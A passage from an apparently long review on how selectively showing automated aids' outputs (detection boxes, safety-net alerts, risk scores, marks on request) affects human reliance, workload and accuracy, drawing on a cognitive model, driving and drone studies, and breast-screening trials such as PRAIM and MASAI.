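where t is the time since each occasion on which the operator had that experience. An experience from one unit of time ago adds 1 to the sum, one from four units ago adds 0.5, and one from 100 units ago adds only 0.1. To make a choice, the model averages the outcomes of its memories, giving more weight to those that are strong and resemble the current situation. It then picks the aid with the shorter expected search time. The model needs no separate mechanism for trust.

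| Information shown | Chose the automated aid | Commander choices where the aid would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data only | 72% | about half |
| Number of sensors only | 67% | about half |
| Both | 82% | 81% |

Showing both facts increased the simulated operators' overall reliance on the aid and made them better at choosing when to avoid it. Hiding either fact would have reduced both total and appropriate reliance.

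The model's estimates of the aid's reliability were 77% to 81%, and people's estimates in an earlier experiment were 74% to 82%, all above the true 70%. One likely reason is that people who use an aid mainly when it will work see it succeed more often than it would overall. A driver who sees only the detector's best detections could overestimate its reliability in the same way.

Lebiere and colleagues then had some simulated operators start with both facts and later see only one. When the remaining fact was the data's age, 65% of these operators' commander choices came when the aid would have failed, compared with 47% for operators who had never seen both. When it was the number of sensors, the figures were 74% and 49%. A designer could apply this to object detection by showing new drivers every box at first and then switching to a selective display.

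Early experience had a particularly strong effect. When extra failures throughout the task reduced the aid's reliability from 70% to 63%, the operators chose the commander 8 to 12 percentage points more often. Concentrating the same number of failures in the first third of the task added another 7 to 9 points. When the aid did unusually well early, they chose the commander 6 to 12 points less often than normal and relied on the aid more in cases where it usually failed. This fits the braking experiments, in which drivers who were used to a perfect system were less prepared for a failure.

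The researchers compared only the basic version of the task with human data. The predicted effects of hiding a fact later or changing the timing of failures still need testing on people. The task also used an image that operators moved around, so it lacked the time pressure of live video.

### Workload and the number of detections

The most direct test of selective presentation in a moving scene would be to show people the same traffic with 6, 15 or 30 boxes and measure their workload, their reliance and what they miss. No such study seems to exist yet, even in the 2025 and 2026 literature. Recent work has varied the type of information or compared AI assistance with none.

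*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this report's topic. Its system adjusts what an automated car shows its passengers. It can turn seven elements on or off, including coloured overlays on detected objects, pedestrians' predicted intentions, other road users' predicted paths and cars hidden behind buildings. It can also change the size or transparency of most of them. After each ride, passengers rate the display, and an optimisation program uses the ratings to choose the next design, with the goal of increasing trust, perceived safety and acceptance while reducing cognitive load.

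Seventy-four people took part online over three days. Passengers whose displays the program kept adjusting after the first day gave better ratings on every measure, including cognitive load. But none of the program's goals reflects how well the car can handle the situation. If a false box makes passengers uneasy, the program's goals favor removing the whole layer of boxes, even when the unease is justified.

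Colley and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which showing the car's own planned path increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased cognitive load. They also describe conflicting results for displays of uncertainty. In one study, a simple symbol increased trust, but in another, a set of bars reduced trust and led drivers to take control sooner. Taking control sooner may be the right response when the car is uncertain, so lower trust is not necessarily bad.

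*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) identifies 57 categories of information from more than 60 existing interfaces, and reports what nine experts said a remote operator needs at each stage of helping a car. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) compares drone operators' ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration with and without AI assistance. This comparison can show whether assistance reduces workload, but not how much of the AI's output to display.

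In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025), operators supervised several simulated drones searching for people while an advice program suggested what to do next. In a preliminary experiment, the drones' alerts and the program's advice appeared in separate tabs. Operators felt pressured to respond to the many alerts and often missed important advice. The researchers then put both in one list, in different colours, without reducing the number of alerts. In the main experiment, the advice improved performance, but the researchers did not test how the number of alerts affected workload.

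Their drones also use two confidence thresholds as an alternative to simply showing or hiding a detection. If a detection's confidence exceeds the higher threshold, the drone stops and waits for the operator to check the detection. If the confidence falls between the two, the drone takes a closer look while the operator receives a temporary alert, which they can ignore if busy. The drone dismisses the detection unless its confidence then rises above the higher threshold.

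Suppose 100 detections fall between the thresholds and 30 of them are real people. If a closer look confirms 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones, the operator has to check 34 detections, of which 27 are real. Checking all 100 would take about three times as many decisions, and hiding them all would mean missing 30 people instead of three. The benefit would be smaller if the closer look failed for the same reason as the first, for example because a tree still covered the person. The extra look also takes flying time. A car gets closer views by driving on, but the driver then has less time to respond.

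## Selective AI display in breast screening

Unlike the displays in the driving and drone studies, selective displays in breast screening are in routine clinical use, with records of what happened to each woman afterwards. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms. When one of them suspects cancer, colleagues often review the case together before deciding whether to call the woman back for more tests (known as "recall", which is unrelated to a detector's recall). Radiologists find cancer in only about six of every 1,000 women screened.

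### An alert that waits for a disagreement

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The 119 radiologists could read each examination in their usual software or in a viewer with AI support. The steps in the AI viewer were as follows.

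1. The radiologist sees a worklist in which the software has tagged more than half of the examinations "normal", because the AI gave them very low scores.
2. The radiologist opens an examination and reads it with no marks on the images.
3. If the radiologist finds it suspicious, no alert appears, whatever the AI's score.
4. If the radiologist judges it normal but the AI's score is in roughly the top 1.5%, an alert appears and marks the suspicious area. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net.
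5. The radiologist then keeps the original reading or changes it.

The AI gives no verdict on the examinations in between, much as in selective prediction. Unlike a selective predictor, which gives its confident answers immediately, the safety net withholds a confident "suspicious" until the radiologist has committed to an answer. Marks can't distract the radiologist from the rest of the image during the first reading, and the radiologist doesn't have to deal with marks on cancers they have already found.

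At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 260,739 of the women.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI's score was high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged the images normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the reading | 1,077 |
| Woman called back | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

A safety-net alert appeared in about one examination in 117, and one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Showing alerts only when the radiologist and the AI disagreed removed 44% of the alerts that the AI score alone would have produced. Radiologists changed their reading after 48% of the alerts they saw. Their median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations with an alert, compared with 30 seconds for those with no AI verdict and 16 seconds for those tagged "normal".

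Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far in writing that the 204 cancers would have been missed without the safety net. Another radiologist also read each examination, often without AI, and might have caught some of them.

It is still unclear whether the radiologists relied on the alerts appropriately, because nobody knew at the time how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts marked real cancers. Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

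The number of alerts per cancer depends on the threshold. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the AI in the GEMINI study flagged 12.4% of examinations for an extra review by a senior reader. These 1,345 reviews led to 55 callbacks and 11 cancer detections, or one cancer per 122 reviews. In a simulation, a stricter threshold would have cut the reviews to 896 and still caught 10 of the cancers, so the other 449 reviews found only one. Senior readers dismissed most of the flags quickly, which limited the extra work from the looser threshold.

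### How the "normal" tag distorted the comparison

PRAIM was observational, and the display influenced which group an examination fell into. Some radiologists used the worklist tags to read all the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this for practical reasons, such as the AI viewer's lack of a synchronised zoom for most of the study. As a result, cancers were more common in the group without AI. The researchers had to change their analysis, weighting the data to make the groups comparable in who read the examinations and whether the AI rated them normal.

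| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women called back, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists with AI found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and called back 2.5% fewer women, though the difference in callbacks could be due to chance. Before adjustment, radiologists with AI called back more women than those without it. The researchers got similar results with other statistical methods, but no method can fully replace random assignment.

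The adjustment also can't remove what radiologists had already learned from the worklist. A radiologist who opened an untagged examination in the ordinary software knew that the AI had not classified it as normal. Cancer turned up in 14 of every 1,000 untagged examinations, more than twice the average rate, so a missing tag was a mild warning. So part of the "without AI" group had a little help from the AI.

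Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may have usefully exploited automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine, by discouraging needless callbacks. The raw counts don't clearly support this. Among examinations that the AI rated normal, radiologists called back 1.2% of the women in the AI group and 1.1% in the other. They also found fewer cancers in these examinations in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000, compared with 2.3), as would be expected if they relied too much on the tag. But there were only 20 cancers in the AI group and 25 in the other, the groups differed in other ways, and over-reliance should also have reduced callbacks.

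In situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, made up about 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. Some in situ cancers never cause harm, so finding more of them may lead to unnecessary treatment. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

### Scores on every examination, marks on some

The Swedish MASAI trial assigned women at random, which avoids PRAIM's main weakness. Its AI, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. That score determined both the number of readers and what they saw (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). The table uses the paper's results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group, leaving out the 0.8% whose examinations got no score.

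| Risk score | Share of women | Readers | AI output on screen | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76% | One | Score only | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 16% | One | Score, then any marks | 212 |
| 10 | 7% | Two | Score, then any marks | 14 |

Lång and colleagues restricted the number of marks because too many could disturb the reading or cause false alarms. A mark was shown only if the examination scored at least 8 and the suspicious area scored above 42 on a scale from 1 to 98. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, add that the marks were hidden at first and that readers were instructed to turn them on at the end of each reading.

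Readers in both MASAI and PRAIM searched the images before seeing any marks. But MASAI readers knew the risk score from the start and could turn on the marks whether or not they disagreed with the AI. Marks were available for up to 23% of MASAI examinations, while PRAIM's alert appeared in 0.9% of examinations.

The researchers showed the score early to bias readers, making them less inclined to suspect cancer in low-risk examinations and more inclined to suspect it in high-risk ones. An ideal reader in signal detection theory would make the same adjustment. At the cancer rates in the table, that reader would need about 400 times as much evidence to call back a woman with a score of 1 to 7 as one with a score of 10.

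Readers also had instructions to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of these women, so they do not seem to have complied blindly. Of the first 189 women in this group they called back, 136 had cancer.

### What MASAI found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the MASAI trial's main result, which concerns interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table combines this paper's figures with the earlier ones from Hernström and colleagues.

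| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms per 1,000 women | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not called back) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

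Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and nearly the same number of false alarms. The 12% drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial met its goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Many may be dangerous cancers caught early, and others may be harmless. Both count as successes in the sensitivity figure, so its rise needs careful interpretation. If interval cancers had not fallen at all, the extra cancers alone would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the improvement. The types of cancer are fairly encouraging, because most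 of the additional ones were small invasive tumours and the lowest grade of the main in situ type did not increase.

### Which part of the package worked

MASAI changed several things at once: how many people read each examination, whether they saw a score or marks, and what they were supposed to do with the highest scores. One reader would not normally find more cancers than two, so the gain probably came from the AI's output or the instruction to call back the top 1%. Readers may also have concentrated better because they had fewer examinations to read. The published comparisons do not separate the effect of the marks from that of the score. A trial would need another group with the same scores and reading rules but no marks to do that.

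Comparisons with other studies provide only weak evidence. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI raised the number of cancers found by 4% to 5%. In the Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists did not see the AI's findings until the consensus meeting. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, examinations with high AI scores went to the meeting even if no radiologist had selected them. Hernström and colleagues think MASAI's larger gain may come from showing readers the AI's output while they read, but they also mention that the software differed.

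*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, combines three large prospective studies, including MASAI, into one estimate but advises against using that estimate because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

### Marks on request

An older experiment came closer to isolating the effect of the display. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* describes how Rianne Hupse and colleagues in the Netherlands had nine screening radiologists and three trainees twice read 200 cases, 80 of them with cancer. In one session, readers first worked unaided and then switched on outlines around every area the software scored above a threshold. In the other, they saw the software's mark and score for a spot, if there was one, only when they clicked on it.

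Readers' average score for locating cancers at settings with few false alarms was 0.57 without help and did not improve with the outlines. With marks on request it rose to 0.62, significantly better than unaided reading (p = 0.009). Hupse and colleagues, quoted in Health Imaging's *Asking for help*, think the outlines disrupted reading by putting false alarms in unexpected places. Radiologists clicked on only a few spots, so they saw fewer false marks when marks appeared on request. The most experienced readers, who did well unaided, gained little or nothing.

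The two displays differed in more than timing. Marks on request came with a score and the outlines did not, so the score may explain part of the advantage. The soft-highlighting experiments suggest that graded information helps by itself. The outlines also appeared after readers had formed an opinion, while readers could click for a mark as they were making up their minds.

An earlier experiment, *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010), also found a benefit from showing marks on request. Average sensitivity at low false-alarm rates rose from 25.1% to 34.8%, while reading time per case rose from 84.7 to 85.9 seconds. Looking up a mark evidently takes little time when the radiologist is already examining that spot.

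Marks shown on request and alerts shown after a disagreement correct different mistakes. The table covers the case where the AI scores the cancers high and the harmless spot low.

| What happens | Marks shown to everyone | Alert after disagreement | Marks on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader overlooks a cancer | Mark appears | Alert appears | Nothing appears |
| Reader notices a cancer but thinks it harmless | Mark appears | Alert appears | Mark appears if the reader clicks |
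| Reader suspects a harmless spot | No mark | Nothing appears | A click shows a low score or no mark |

Display on request can help a reader who is worried about a harmless spot, whereas an alert from PRAIM's safety net can only add suspicion. However, it cannot help with a cancer that the reader never notices. A system could combine the two by letting readers query any spot while they read and alerting them afterwards if they have passed over something with a high score.

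### Showing only the all-clear

The system in *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) did the opposite of a safety net, as it never marked anything as suspicious. Radiologists saw a green result when the AI's score fell below a threshold and a gray "noncontributory" result otherwise. After the system came into use, callbacks fell for green cases but rose for gray and mixed ones.

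Radiologists may have taken gray as a warning, despite the label's instruction to ignore it. That would be partly rational, because people who know when the all-clear appears can infer a warning from its absence. In the researchers' retrospective test, a threshold at about the 44th percentile put no cancers in the cleared group, so the remaining examinations would have contained cancer at nearly 1.8 times the average rate. However, the clinical comparison was before-and-after, so other changes at the clinic could have contributed to the result, and gray cases are also harder by definition.

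The breast-screening display showed only low scores, as an all-clear, so a withheld score had to be a higher one. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study may have drawn the opposite conclusion from a withheld score, but their display showed both high and low scores.

### Recent reader studies

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of 10 British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read mammograms with and without AI. When the AI wrongly suggested no cancer, median sensitivity dropped from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Readers also looked at the cancers the AI missed less often and for less time. The drop was larger than in the film-reading study by Alberdi and colleagues, and here the same people read with and without the AI.

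Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that on healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, specificity was higher with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). Readers working alone had also been suspicious of most of these cases, and with the AI they seem to have reviewed the marks quickly and dismissed more of them. For these experienced readers, the absence of AI marks therefore did more harm than false marks.

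That result applies differently to the different AI outputs in PRAIM and MASAI. Readers see a "normal" tag or a low risk score before they start searching the images, so it can shorten their search. They learn that there is no safety-net alert only after judging the images normal, so its absence can't affect that search. But readers who expect the safety net to catch their mistakes might still search less carefully.

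Starting from the AI's opinion also has drawbacks. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists reviewed a first reading by either an AI or a colleague. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first, and would have led to more callbacks in ordinary screening (20.8% versus 16.8%), probably because this AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers.

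None of these experiments compares an immediate display with a delayed or selective one. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, who conducted another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, are working on this. According to a July 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, they were running further experiments on whether AI information should appear as soon as a radiologist opens a case or only on request. They were also developing ways to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that it could offer support only where it would probably help. No results of the timing comparison seem to have appeared yet.

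Such experiments will probably have to use sets of cases chosen to include many cancers, because a trial in ordinary screening would be enormous. If one display led radiologists to find 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another led them to find 5.8, a trial would need about 266,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is five times as many per group as in MASAI. But radiologists who expect many cancers have more reason to keep searching when the AI shows nothing, so the experiments could underestimate how much radiologists rely on the absence of AI marks in ordinary screening.
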